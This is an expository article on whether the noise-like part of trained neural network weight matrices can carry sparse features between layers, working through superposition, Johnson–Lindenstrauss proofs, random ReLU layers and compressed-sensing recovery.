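# Random Weights as Channels for Features in Neural Networks

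## Features, weight matrices and the claim about random weights

An artificial neural network passes numbers that describe an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, through a series of layers to produce numbers that describe an output. Most of what a network has learned is stored in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. Engineers first fill these tables with random numbers, which training then changes step by step.

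Statistical analysis of a trained weight matrix often shows that it acts much more strongly in some directions than chance would allow, while the remainder looks random. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, has concentrated on the strong directions. However, multiplying by a random matrix preserves most of the information in a vector made from a few components out of a long list, so weights that look like noise could still pass a great deal of information from one layer to the next. It is harder to establish whether trained networks use them that way.

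### Layers, features and superposition

The numbers that one layer passes to the next are called activations. They form a vector x of length d, where d is the layer's width. The next layer multiplies x by a weight matrix W and then applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result. One common choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function, successive layers could be replaced by a single layer, since multiplying by two matrices in a row is the same as multiplying by their product.

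A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, with a value that is zero when the property is absent. That a text is a question could be one feature, and that it concerns dogs another. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give a precise form to the common assumption about how activations encode such properties, the linear representation hypothesis. Each feature i has a fixed feature direction a_i, and the activations are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value z_i of its feature:

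x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + … + z_m a_m = Az

The m columns of the matrix A are the feature directions. A feature can depend on the input in a complicated way, because only the step from feature values to activations has to be linear.

The formula allows m to exceed d. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed that real networks represent more features than they have dimensions, using directions that are only nearly at right angles. This is called *superposition*. The idea had precursors in neuroscience and earlier interpretability work, but the hypothesis in its present form comes from that paper. In its central experiment, they trained a network to compress five feature values into two numbers and then recover all five, using the same matrix in reverse, an added constant and a ReLU. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most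 important and dropped the other three. When each feature was mostly zero, it stored all five, overlapping in the plane. A version without the ReLU never did this, however rare the features were. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would generalize to real networks.

*Sparsity* made the difference. A feature is active when its value is not zero, and k is the number of features active on one input. Inputs are sparse when k is much smaller than m. Language is plausibly sparse, since any one sentence touches on few of the things a sentence could be about.

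The later arithmetic uses a reference example with m = 1,000,000 features, of which k = 50 are active at once with value 1, in a layer of width d = 4,096. The width is realistic. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) lists it for LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, three openly available language models. The values of m and k are round assumptions rather than measurements. With these sizes, there are about 244 features per dimension, and one feature in 20,000 is active.

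### Reading a feature

A later layer, or a researcher's probe, reads feature i by taking the inner product of the activations with a reader direction b_i. Multiplying out the sum gives

⟨b_i, x⟩ = z_i ⟨b_i, a_i⟩ + (the sum of z_j ⟨b_i, a_j⟩ over all other features j)

If ⟨b_i, a_i⟩ is 1, the first term is the desired value. The rest is *interference*, the error from other active features whose directions overlap with the reader direction.

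A feature's own direction is not always the best reader for it. Suppose a_1 = (1, 0) and a_2 = (0.6, 0.8). Reading with a_1 gives z_1 + 0.6 z_2, which is badly off whenever the second feature is active, while reading with (1, −0.75) gives exactly z_1. Garg and colleagues stress that feature directions may overlap a good deal, provided that each reader direction is nearly at right angles to the feature directions it is not meant to read. With more features than dimensions, though, no choice of readers removes all interference. That would require the matrix of all ⟨b_i, a_j⟩ to be the identity, which has rank m, but its rank is at most d.

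In the reference example the interference is tolerable on a typical input. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Some costs of superposition* pointed out that two random unit vectors in d dimensions have a typical inner product of 1/√d, which is 1/64 at width 4,096. The post had used a worst-case figure, √(8 ln m / d), which is about 0.16 here. If feature directions are random and each reader equals its feature direction, fifty active features contribute fifty small errors of mixed sign. These add up like a random walk to about √50/64 ≈ 0.11, against a true value of 0 or 1. If all fifty errors had their typical size and the same sign, the total would be 0.78. A ReLU with a negative constant added can remove errors of around 0.11, which is why Elhage and colleagues emphasized the nonlinearity.

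### Singular values

To describe the part of a matrix that looks random, researchers first break the matrix up by strength, using the singular value decomposition. For example, the matrix W with rows (6, 8) and (4, −3) sends the input (0.6, 0.8) to (10, 0) and the input (0.8, −0.6) to (0, 5). Both inputs have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the two outputs are also at right angles. Every other input is a mixture of these two, so W only stretches one direction by 10 and the other by 5 and turns the results to new positions. The stretch factors, 10 and 5, are its *singular values*. Every matrix has such a description, whatever its size.

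The decomposition also writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces, one for each singular value. In the example, the piece for 10 has rows (6, 8) and (0, 0), and the piece for 5 has rows (0, 0) and (4, −3). Deleting the weaker piece keeps 80% of the matrix, measured by the sum of its squared entries, but completely removes a feature whose direction is (0.8, −0.6). The worry about random-looking weights is that deleting them could remove features in the same way on a much larger scale.

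A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 4,096 singular values. If its entries are independent random numbers with standard deviation 1/64, then in theory almost all of the singular values lie between 0 and 2, distributed along a smooth curve given by the Marchenko–Pastur law. Researchers compare a trained matrix with that curve. Singular values beyond the curve's edge are called outliers, and the rest are called the bulk. The noise-like part of a weight matrix is the component that is indistinguishable from a random matrix in tests of this kind, and in practice most researchers equate it with the bulk.

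### Why randomness can survive training

Weights start at random values because if every weight in a layer began with the same value, every unit would receive the same updates and the units would remain identical. The usual initialization methods give the entries of a d × d matrix a typical size of about 1/√d.

Training can alter what a layer computes without changing those entries much. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) compares the sizes of the starting matrix and a training update, assuming that updates are large enough to change the layer's output noticeably. For an n-by-n matrix, the starting entries have size 1/√n and the entries of the update have size 1/n, ignoring constants. At width 4,096, that is 0.016 against 0.00024. The update's entries can be this small because their effects add up. A matrix whose entries all equal 1/n stretches the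 direction (1, 1, …, 1) by a factor of 1, which is comparable to the most that the random starting matrix stretches any direction.

That reasoning covers one training step, but a real run takes many. Many runs also regularize by steadily shrinking the weights, which erodes their starting values. How much randomness remains at the end therefore has to be measured, and the results differ by task. In *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026) trained wide image networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found the random bulk unchanged after thousands of steps, with a few outliers detached from it. When they trained GPT-style language models on four billion tokens of text, the whole distribution of singular values changed shape. They attribute this to the number of possible outputs, which is roughly 50,000 vocabulary items for the language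 models and ten classes for the image networks. For language models, then, describing the trained weights as the original noise plus a few learned directions is at best approximate.

How closely a matrix follows the random curve also depends on its type. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) examined the language models BERT, Pythia and an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Attention, which moves information between words in these models, uses several weight matrices. The query matrices, which help determine what each word attends to, departed clearly from the random curve, while the attention-output matrices, which write the result back, stayed close to it. Staats and colleagues fitted the curve to each matrix's own variance because regularization had changed the scale of some matrices. A matrix can therefore keep the statistics of a random matrix even when its original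 numbers have changed. GPT-2's table of word vectors, with 50,257 rows and 768 columns, is another example. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) reports some 10 to 30 outliers above a bulk that closely follows a generalized form of the random law.

Researchers commonly write a trained weight matrix as signal plus noise, as *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (2025) does. This equation is easy to take too literally. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) adopts it explicitly as a modeling device, and Dewage and colleagues treat their split as a proxy rather than proof that everything below the threshold is noise. Learned content spread thinly over many singular values would also fall in the bulk.

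### The argument

With these pieces in place the claim about random weights takes five steps.

1. A random matrix approximately preserves the geometry of sparse feature vectors, meaning their lengths and the distances between them.
2. The activations of trained networks are sparse combinations of feature directions.
3. Later layers can learn to read features where the random matrix sends them.
4. Trained weight matrices contain a noise-like part.
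5. So the noise-like part can carry features from one layer to the next, and an analysis that discards it may discard some of what the network does.

Step 1 is mathematics. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma bounds the distortion, and compressed sensing theory gives conditions for recovering the active features afterwards. Step 2 is an empirical hypothesis with decent support. Researchers can often read properties out of activations with linear probes and change a model's behavior by adding a direction to them, though neither result shows that all of the activations have this form. Step 4 holds in the weak sense that researchers have detected a noise-like part in many trained matrices.

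Step 3 is the part of the argument most open to doubt. A suitable reader certainly exists. The matrix W sends feature direction a_i to W a_i, and because W roughly preserves inner products, reading with W a_i after the matrix (the matched reader) is almost as good as reading with a_i before it. But training may not find this reader. One reason to think it could is that, as Yang and colleagues write out, a training update on a single example changes a layer's weights along the activations coming into that layer. Those activations are built from the vectors W a_i of the active features, so the updates to the next layer already lie in the right directions. This doesn't establish that enough updates accumulate to separate one feature from a million others. Training could also change W instead and route a useful feature through the strong, learned directions. Finally, the noise-like part of W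 never acts alone, so anything that reads from it also receives the learned part's output.

The argument is also weak where it moves from "can" to "does". Step 5 is only the claim that the noise-like part *can* carry features, not that trained networks use it to do so. One popular kind of evidence for the stronger claim comes from sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions, in the hope that each direction is a feature people can describe in words. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied them to language-model architectures with random parameters and found describability scores surprisingly similar to those for a trained model. Finding readable features downstream of random weights therefore does not show that a network has learned to use those weights to carry them.

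Deleting weights is a more direct test. Dewage and colleagues removed randomly chosen singular values below their noise threshold from the attention matrices of LLaMA-2-7B, about 1,455 of 4,096 per matrix. The model's accuracy on MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge, fell from 45.8% to 32.9%, so the bulk evidently affects performance. Dewage and colleagues attribute the loss to secondary learned structure hidden in the bulk, an explanation that competes with the idea of a random channel. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* cautions that if even random models can perform structured tasks, inspecting parameter matrices without watching behavior may reveal little about what a model has learned.

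### Four meanings of "faithful"

Much confusion about random channels comes from the word "faithful", which can mean at least four things. A matrix may *preserve distances*, so that the distances between inputs stay in about the same proportion. It may keep the active features *recoverable by some method*, however elaborate. It may keep them *readable by one linear map*, with a single fixed set of reader directions that works for every sparse input. Or the network may *actually read* the features, so that its later computation depends on them.

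Preserving distances between sparse vectors is closely linked to recovering them. If a matrix maps every two different sparse vectors to different outputs, an exhaustive search could always identify the right one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example where recovery fails. Three features with nonnegative values lie in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active, projecting onto each direction and applying a ReLU recovers its value exactly. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel to the zero vector, which is also the output when no features are active, so no method can tell the two inputs apart.

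A feature can be recoverable without being linearly readable. Shi and colleagues store two features, each either 0 or 1, in a single number as their difference, z_1 − z_2. A ReLU readout is wrong only when both features are active, so its error becomes negligible as the features become rare. The best linear readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. A poor linear probe score is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing. Garg and colleagues prove that the gap persists at scale, where reading every feature with one linear map takes a substantially wider layer than recovering them with a nonlinear method.

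Whether a network uses a feature is a separate question from whether a probe can read or reconstruct it. A network may ignore a feature that any probe can read, and a later layer may depend on a feature too blurred for a probe to reconstruct accurately. For this reason, Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels and place causal use well above readability. To show causal use, researchers have to remove or strengthen the feature inside the network and check that behavior changes through the pathway in question.

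## How well a random matrix preserves distances

The claim that random weights can carry features begins with a theorem that William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved in 1984. They showed that a linear map can take any N points into a space whose dimension grows only with the logarithm of N, while changing the distance between any pair by at most a chosen percentage. A random matrix chosen without looking at the points usually works if the space has slightly more dimensions than the theorem requires. In a network, the points could be the activations on N different inputs, or N feature directions.

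### The lemma and its proof

Take N points x_1, …, x_N in a space of d dimensions and a distortion ε between 0 and 1/2. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees a matrix W with d′ rows, where d′ is proportional to ln N / ε², such that for every pair of points

(1 − ε) ‖x_i − x_j‖² ≤ ‖W x_i − W x_j‖² ≤ (1 + ε) ‖x_i − x_j‖²

The inequality bounds squared distances, so the relative error in the distances themselves is roughly half as large. With ε = 0.2, a distance of 1 ends up between 0.89 and 1.10. The required width does not depend on the original dimension d.

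The original proof used geometry on high-dimensional spheres. *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss* (Dasgupta and Gupta, 2003) uses elementary probability instead, and the argument is especially short if the entries of W are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/d′. Since W is linear, W x_i − W x_j = W(x_i − x_j), so it is enough to show that W roughly preserves the lengths of the N(N − 1)/2 difference vectors. Rescaling a vector rescales its image by the same factor, so we can assume each difference has length 1.

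For one such unit vector u, the first entry of Wu is the inner product of u with the first row of W. It is a weighted sum of independent normal numbers, so it is normal, with variance (u_1² + … + u_d²)/d′ = 1/d′. All entries of Wu have this distribution, and they are independent because the rows of W are. Therefore d′‖Wu‖² is a sum of d′ independent squared standard normal numbers, known as a chi-square variable with d′ degrees of freedom. Its mean is d′ and its variance is 2d′, so ‖Wu‖² has mean 1 and standard deviation √(2/d′), which is 0.022 at width 4,096. These values don't depend on d because the calculation uses only the length of u.

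A typical error of 2% is not yet enough, because a million points have half a trillion pairs and some of those will be unlucky. The proof needs to bound how often a large error occurs. For a standard normal number z and any λ between 0 and 1/2, the average of e^(λz²) is (1 − 2λ)^(−1/2). A positive quantity can't exceed t times its average with probability greater than 1/t (Markov's inequality), and applying this to e^(λd′‖Wu‖²) gives

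P(‖Wu‖² ≥ 1 + ε) ≤ (1 − 2λ)^(−d′/2) · e^(−λd′(1 + ε))

The best choice is λ = ε/(2(1 + ε)), which turns the right-hand side into exp(−(d′/2)(ε − ln(1 + ε))). Because ln(1 + ε) is at most ε − ε²/2 + ε³/3, the probability is at most

exp(−(d′/2)(ε²/2 − ε³/3))

The same steps with a negative λ give this bound again for the chance that ‖Wu‖² falls below 1 − ε.

What remains is to cover all pairs at once, and here a crude tool suffices. The probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). Each of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs can fail in two ways, so the chance of any failure is at most N(N − 1) times the expression above. If

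d′ ≥ 4 ln N / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

then the expression is at most 1/N², and the total is at most 1 − 1/N. Some draw of W must therefore preserve every distance.

### What the formula gives at realistic widths

For N = 1,000,000, the numerator 4 ln N is about 55.3, so the formula requires about 11,800 dimensions at ε = 0.1 and about 3,200 at ε = 0.2. A layer of width 4,096 corresponds to ε ≈ 0.175. Squaring the number of points to a trillion only doubles the required width, while halving ε roughly quadruples it.

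Without the cubic term, ε at width 4,096 would be √(8 ln N / d′) ≈ 0.164, the worst-case overlap used in the LessWrong post on the costs of superposition. The guarantee covers even the most distorted of half a trillion pairs, about eight standard deviations out, whereas a typical pair is off by 0.022. For a pair chosen in advance, the chance of an error above 0.1 at this width is less than 1 in 7,000. A network can probably tolerate a few badly distorted pairs, so the lemma's guarantee is stronger than a useful channel needs.

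The formula guarantees little about a single random draw, though. It bounds the probability of failure by 1 − 1/N, so when N is one million, the guaranteed chance of success is only one in a million. Adding 2 ln 100 to the numerator lowers the bound on failure to 1%. At width 4,096, this raises ε only from 0.175 to about 0.19.

*An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms* (2021) explains that Indyk and Motwani's version of the lemma for Gaussian matrices had an extra term that grew with ln ln N, which Dasgupta and Gupta's argument removes. Later, more complicated expressions reduce the required width by a further 10% to 40% in many settings. The entries also don't have to be normal. *On Sparsity and Sub-Gaussianity in the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma* (2024) proves the lemma with width 8 ln N / (ε² − ε³) for any independent entries that have the right mean and variance and whose tails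 are no heavier than a normal distribution's, meaning that the average of e^(λT) is at most e^(λ²/2) for the rescaled entry T. Coin flips between +1/√d′ and −1/√d′ qualify, as do uniform random numbers, which many initializers use. At ε = 0.1, allowing these other distributions raises the required width only from about 11,800 to 12,300.

The proof requires that the points not depend on W, because the difference vector u must stay fixed while W varies. This holds in an untrained network, where the activations that reach W depend only on the data and on earlier weights. Training breaks this condition, because the updates to earlier layers depend on W and can steer activations towards directions in which W distorts lengths unusually strongly. Such directions always exist when W reduces the width. For example, any matrix that maps 16,384 dimensions to 4,096 sends a subspace of at least 12,288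 dimensions to zero. After training, the lemma still gives a reasonable expectation about distances, but researchers would have to measure whether it holds.

The list of points also has to be finite. With 50 of a million features active, there are about 10^235 possible combinations of active features. A guarantee for every sparse input therefore requires the theory of sparse recovery, which replaces the list with a condition on all sparse vectors at once.

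### Could any other map do better?

The lemma makes no use of the data, but for worst-case data even a map designed for the particular points cannot use far fewer dimensions. *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is optimal for linear dimensionality reduction* (Larsen and Nelson, 2014) proves this for linear maps, and *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma* (Larsen and Nelson, 2016) extends the result to nonlinear maps. For nearly the whole useful range of ε, there are sets of N points that no map can send into fewer than a constant times ln(ε²N)/ε² dimensions while keeping distances within ε.

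Their hard sets resemble sets of feature vectors. Each contains the coordinate directions e_j, one for each possible feature, and many vectors y_S, where y_S is the sum of the k directions in a set S, divided by √k. The inner product of y_S with e_j is 1/√k if j belongs to S and 0 otherwise. With k = 1/(256ε²), the gap between the two cases is 16ε. Fifty active features (k = 50) correspond to ε ≈ 0.009.

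Suppose that some map keeps all the distances within ε. It then keeps these inner products within 4ε, which leaves a gap of at least 8ε, so the mapped points determine every set S exactly. Points in d′ dimensions need only about d′ bits each if they are rounded as coarsely as the gap allows (getting the rounding that efficient is the hard part of the proof). These bits must be enough to distinguish all the possible collections of sets, which gives the lower bound on d′. Preserving distances between sparse vectors is useful because it preserves the list of active features, and it takes many dimensions for the same reason.

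*The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* (Jain, 2026) closed the remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds. Up to a constant factor, the best possible dimension is the smallest of d, N − 1 and ln(2 + ε²N)/ε², and a linear map achieves it. Jain builds this map for the particular points, rather than drawing it once at random, using a random walk that repeatedly halves the matrix's rank while keeping the lengths of the difference vectors nearly unchanged. For a million points and ε = 0.1, the logarithm falls from ln N ≈ 13.8 to 9.2, so tailoring the matrix to the points reduces the dimension by about a third, ignoring constant factors. The reduction becomes large only when ε is close to its useful minimum, around 0.004 for a million points.

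These bounds apply to the hardest sets of points, and real activations may be much easier to compress. Larsen and Nelson note that projecting any set of points onto its span preserves every distance exactly, so points that lie in a 100-dimensional subspace need only 100 dimensions. Training can find such a subspace, but a random matrix is chosen without using the data. Learned directions therefore have an advantage when the data occupy few dimensions, while random ones are close to optimal when the data are spread out.

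### Inner products

Networks read activations with inner products, so the lemma has to carry over to those. It does, but in a weaker form. For any two vectors,

⟨x, y⟩ = (‖x + y‖² − ‖x − y‖²)/4

Suppose that W preserves both squared lengths on the right to within a factor of 1 ± ε. Then the error in ⟨Wx, Wy⟩ is at most (ε/4)(‖x + y‖² + ‖x − y‖²), which equals (ε/2)(‖x‖² + ‖y‖²). For unit vectors this is ε. Because W is linear, vectors of other lengths can be scaled to length 1 first and scaled back afterwards, which gives

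|⟨Wx, Wy⟩ − ⟨x, y⟩| ≤ ε ‖x‖ ‖y‖

The right-hand side doesn't include the inner product. A random matrix preserves a distance of 0.01 to within a few percent, but its error on an inner product of 0.01 between unit vectors doesn't depend on the size of that inner product.

For a Gaussian matrix W and unit vectors x and y, ⟨Wx, Wy⟩ has mean ⟨x, y⟩ and variance (1 + ⟨x, y⟩²)/d′. At width d′ = 4,096, the typical error is 0.016 if the vectors are orthogonal and 0.021 if their inner product is 0.9. That is an error of about 2% for the inner product of 0.9, but for an inner product of 0.01 the typical error is larger than the inner product itself and often reverses its sign. Feature directions that were exactly orthogonal also acquire an overlap of about 0.016.

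The error depends on the length of x, which matters when x is a sum of many features and the matched reader W a_i reads one of them. In the reference example, x has length about √50, so a random W adds an error of about 0.11, the same size as the interference already present before W is applied.

The implication from distances to inner products can't simply be reversed. Larsen and Nelson point out that preserving inner products to within a fixed ε does not preserve every distance to within a relative error of ε, because two points may be much closer together than ε. For example, if two inputs differ only in one faint feature, a map could preserve every inner product to within 0.01 and still send both inputs to the same point.

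### When the width does not shrink

Many weight matrices have at least as many outputs as inputs, and a matrix of that shape can preserve every distance exactly, as the identity matrix and any rotation do. If W is a random rotation of a 4,096-dimensional space, then ‖Wx‖ = ‖x‖ and ⟨Wx, Wy⟩ = ⟨x, y⟩ for any number of vectors, even ones that depend on W. The matched reader W a_i therefore gives exactly the same reading after the matrix as a_i gave before it. Some engineers initialize networks with random rotations, and such a layer adds no error at initialization.

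The original construction for the lemma rotates the space at random, keeps the first d′ coordinates and multiplies them by √(d/d′) to restore the average length. Rotation preserves distances, so all the distortion comes from discarding the other coordinates.

A square matrix of independent Gaussian entries is invertible with probability 1, because its determinant vanishes only if the entries satisfy an exact equation. In principle, then, its output determines its input exactly. But at width 4,096 its singular values run from 2 almost down to 0, with about 260 of them below 0.1, and standard random-matrix theory puts the smallest at about 1/7,500. The matrix therefore stretches one direction about 15,000 times as much as another, which makes it badly conditioned. Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015) warned in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* that near-square layers can deform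 distances drastically and leave it unclear whether the input can be recovered.

This is consistent with the 2% typical error found above, which applies to a vector chosen without reference to W. Such a vector has only a small component along the few directions that W shrinks badly. Finding those directions requires examining W.

Whether a later layer can undo the matrix depends on how much noise enters after it. Suppose that a reader direction b, of length 1, reads a feature before a square Gaussian W. Some direction c always gives exactly the same reading after W. It must be perpendicular to the images under W of all 4,095 directions perpendicular to b, so it lies on a single line. The projection of Wb onto that line is random, with a typical size of only 1/64, so c must be long to compensate. Its length is 64/|g|, where g is a standard normal number, and the median length is about 95.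 The exact reader therefore magnifies any disturbance that enters after W, such as the output of another component, typically by a factor of about 95. The matched reader has a length of about 1 and does not magnify the disturbance, but it has the error of 0.11.

A random matrix distorts lengths much less when its output dimension d′ is well above its input dimension d. If its entries have variance 1/d′, its singular values lie between about 1 − √(d/d′) and 1 + √(d/d′). For a map from 4,096 to 16,384 dimensions, this range is 0.5 to 1.5, so every vector keeps at least about half its length, and the shortest vector that reads a feature exactly from the output is at most about twice as long as the original reader. Among the cases where an inverse exists (d′ ≥ d), the square case is the worst, because the lower end of the range falls to about 0.

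The lemma is therefore needed in two situations. The first is when the width shrinks, so no inverse exists. In the reference example, this happens when a million feature values become 4,096 activations, before W is applied. It also happens inside attention, where a layer of width 4,096 commonly has 32 heads that each project the activations down to 128 numbers. At width 128, the lemma gives no guarantee for a million points, and even with ε = 0.5 it covers only 14. But one pair's squared distance typically changes by only 12.5%, so most of the geometry is preserved even without the guarantee. The second situation is when the width does not shrink but the reader can't invert the matrix, because of noise or the use of matched readers. A nonlinear function between the matrix and the reader can also prevent inversion.

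### Adding a ReLU

In most networks, a nonlinear function follows many of the weight matrices. Giryes and colleagues considered layers that apply a random Gaussian matrix and then a ReLU, which sets about half of the outputs to zero and so could plausibly distort distances a lot. They argued that such layers preserve the metric structure of the data, meaning that the output distance between two points is, up to a small error δ, a fixed function of the points' lengths and the angle between them.

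The layer width required by the theorem of Giryes and colleagues depends on the complexity of the data rather than the number of points. Their measure of complexity is the Gaussian mean width ω, roughly how far the data set extends in a random direction. For data made from k active features out of m, ω is of order √(k ln(m/k)), which is about 22 in the reference example. The width must be at least a constant times ω⁴/δ⁴. Even if the constant were 1, that would be some 2.5 billion at δ = 0.1, so the guarantee doesn't cover any practical layer. The formula for the average distance holds at every width, however, and the claim that drew attention was about its shape. Giryes and colleagues say that the layer shrinks the distance between two points more if the angle between them is smaller. Since examples of the same class tend to lie at small angles to each other, a random network would pull them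 together before any training.

Gulcu and Güngör (2019), in *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"*, agreed that distances are preserved but argued that the relation with the angle goes in the opposite direction. The disagreement is over a sign, and a short calculation settles it.

Let x and y be unit vectors at angle θ, and let W have entries of variance 1/d′. Expanding the square, the expected squared distance between ReLU(Wx) and ReLU(Wy) is the expected squared length of each output minus twice their expected inner product. Each entry of Wx is positive half the time, so ReLU keeps half of the squared length on average, which makes the first two terms 1/2 each. The inner product gets a contribution only from rows of W that have a positive inner product with both x and y. Averaging over the direction of a row gives

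E⟨ReLU(Wx), ReLU(Wy)⟩ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/(2π)

Subtracting twice this from 1 leaves

1 − cos θ − ψ, where ψ = (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π

Before the layer, the squared distance between x and y was 2 − 2 cos θ. So the layer halves the squared distance and then subtracts ψ, which grows from 0 at θ = 0 to 1 at θ = 180°. Giryes and colleagues added ψ instead of subtracting it.

| Angle between x and y | Squared distance before | After random layer and ReLU | Ratio | Ratio if ψ is added | Angle after |
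|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 9.8° |
| 45° | 0.586 | 0.245 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 41° |
| 90° | 2 | 0.682 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 71° |
| 135° | 3.414 | 0.952 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 87° |
| 180° | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 90° |

Distances shrink least at small angles. The last row can be checked by hand. If y = −x, then each entry of ReLU(Wx) − ReLU(−Wx) is the matching entry of Wx, so the squared distance after the layer is ‖Wx‖², or about 1, compared with 4 before. The version with ψ added can't be right at 90 degrees, because it predicts a squared distance of 1.32, and two vectors with squared length 1/2 and no negative entries can't be more than a squared distance of 1 apart.

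The correct distance follows from the original paper's separate theorem on angles. That theorem puts the cosine of the output angle at cos θ + ψ, so two outputs of squared length 1/2 are a squared distance of 1 − cos θ − ψ apart. Gulcu and Güngör therefore kept the angle theorem and corrected the distance bounds, so that the squared distance after the layer is between a quarter and a half of its value before. In *Correction*, Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2020) agreed that one formula was mistaken but maintained that the error affected only one claim in the paper.

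The corrected result is more encouraging for a channel that carries features. If the feature directions are nearly at right angles, two inputs that share 49 of their 50 active features are at an angle of about 11 degrees, and the layer multiplies their squared distance by 0.48. Initializers for ReLU networks usually double the variance of the weights, which raises the factor to 0.96. Relative to the overall scale, the distances between the inputs that are hardest to tell apart therefore shrink very little, while pairs that were already far apart move closer together. For inputs of equal length, the layer also preserves the order of distances, because 1 − cos θ − ψ increases steadily with θ. Unlike the distortion in the lemma, this compression is systematic. Making the layer wider reduces the random fluctuation around the formula but does not bring the ratio at 90 degrees closer to the ratio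 at 10.

The effect compounds with depth. When two inputs at 90 degrees to each other pass through four wide random layers, the angle between them falls to 71, 60, 53 and then 47 degrees. The differences between inputs shrink relative to what the inputs share, so any noise added along the way matters more.

Giryes and colleagues also compared random networks with trained ones. They trained small image classifiers on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, then measured the ratio between two images' distance at the input and their distance after the last convolutional layer. For randomly chosen pairs, training changed the distribution of these ratios only slightly. The effect was clearer at the edges of the classes, where training brought the farthest images of the same class closer together and moved the closest images of different classes farther apart. These results are consistent with training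 leaving most of the random geometry unchanged and adjusting it where errors occur. But the measurements can't show that the remaining randomness in the weights preserved the distances, because they cover whole layers, including the learned parts.

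## Recovering the active features after a random projection

Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that took shape around 2004, provides a guarantee that holds for every sparse input, which the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma does not. It also provides a way to compute the feature values from the compressed activations.

### A condition on every sparse vector

A vector of feature values z is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero. The matrix A, whose columns are the feature directions, has the *restricted isometry property* of order k with constant δ_k if every k-sparse z satisfies

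(1 − δ_k) ‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + δ_k) ‖z‖²

A matrix with a million columns and 4,096 rows sends a subspace of at least 995,904 dimensions to zero. If δ_k is below 1, the only k-sparse vector in that subspace is the zero vector.

Recovery depends on the condition at order 2k, because the difference between two k-sparse vectors z and z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. If δ_2k < 1, then Az and Az′ are different whenever z and z′ are distinct. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) includes the lower half of this inequality, at order 2k, in its formal version of the linear representation hypothesis, because this bound makes the feature values a function of the activations. In the reference example, the condition applies to every set of 100 columns out of a million. There are too many sets to check one by one, but a short probability argument shows that random matrices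 have the property if they have enough rows.

### From a list of points to all sparse vectors

*A Simple Proof of the Restricted Isometry Property for Random Matrices* (Baraniuk, Davenport and colleagues, 2008) derives the property from the inequality behind the distance lemma, which bounds the chance that a random matrix changes the length of one fixed vector by much. Suppose A is a d × m Gaussian matrix whose entries have variance 1/d, and fix a set of k columns. The feature vectors that use only those columns form a k-dimensional subspace. This subspace contains infinitely many unit vectors, but each lies within δ/4 of some member of a finite *net* of at most (12/δ)^k of them.

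The inequality, applied to each point of the net, shows that with high probability A stretches none of them by more than a factor of 1 + δ/2. To extend this to the rest of the subspace, let 1 + β be the largest factor by which A stretches any unit vector u in it. Each u has a net point q within δ/4, so

‖Au‖ ≤ ‖Aq‖ + ‖A(u − q)‖ ≤ 1 + δ/2 + (1 + β)δ/4

This also holds for the most stretched u, so β ≤ δ/2 + (1 + β)δ/4, and solving for β gives β ≤ δ. A similar step shows that no unit vector shrinks below 1 − δ.

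There are at most (em/k)^k ways to choose the k columns. Adding up the failure probabilities over all of them and over both directions of error, Baraniuk and colleagues bound the chance that A fails anywhere by

2 exp(−c₀d + k[ln(em/k) + ln(12/δ)]), where c₀ = δ²/16 − δ³/48

The bound is tiny once d exceeds a constant times k ln(m/k), where the constant depends only on δ. This threshold grows logarithmically with the number of features m, as the threshold in the distance lemma did with the number of points. It grows almost in proportion to the number of active features k, because each one adds a dimension to every subspace that the net has to cover.

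### Basis pursuit

The property guarantees that only one k-sparse z fits the activations x, but it doesn't provide a way to find z. The obvious method is to look for the sparsest z that satisfies Az = x. Rauhut, Schnass and Vandergheynst point out in *Compressed Sensing and Redundant Dictionaries* that this search is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for the general case.

*Basis pursuit* minimizes the sum of the absolute values of the entries of z, ‖z‖₁, instead of the number of nonzero entries, subject to Az = x. This can be solved as a standard linear program. Suppose three features in two dimensions have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and only the third is active, with value 1, so that x = (0.6, 0.8). The feature values (0.6, 0.8, 0) produce the same activations as the true answer (0, 0, 1), but their absolute values sum to 1.4 instead of 1, so basis pursuit chooses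 the true answer. Minimizing the sum of squares would give (0.3, 0.4, 0.5), which spreads the activity over all three features.

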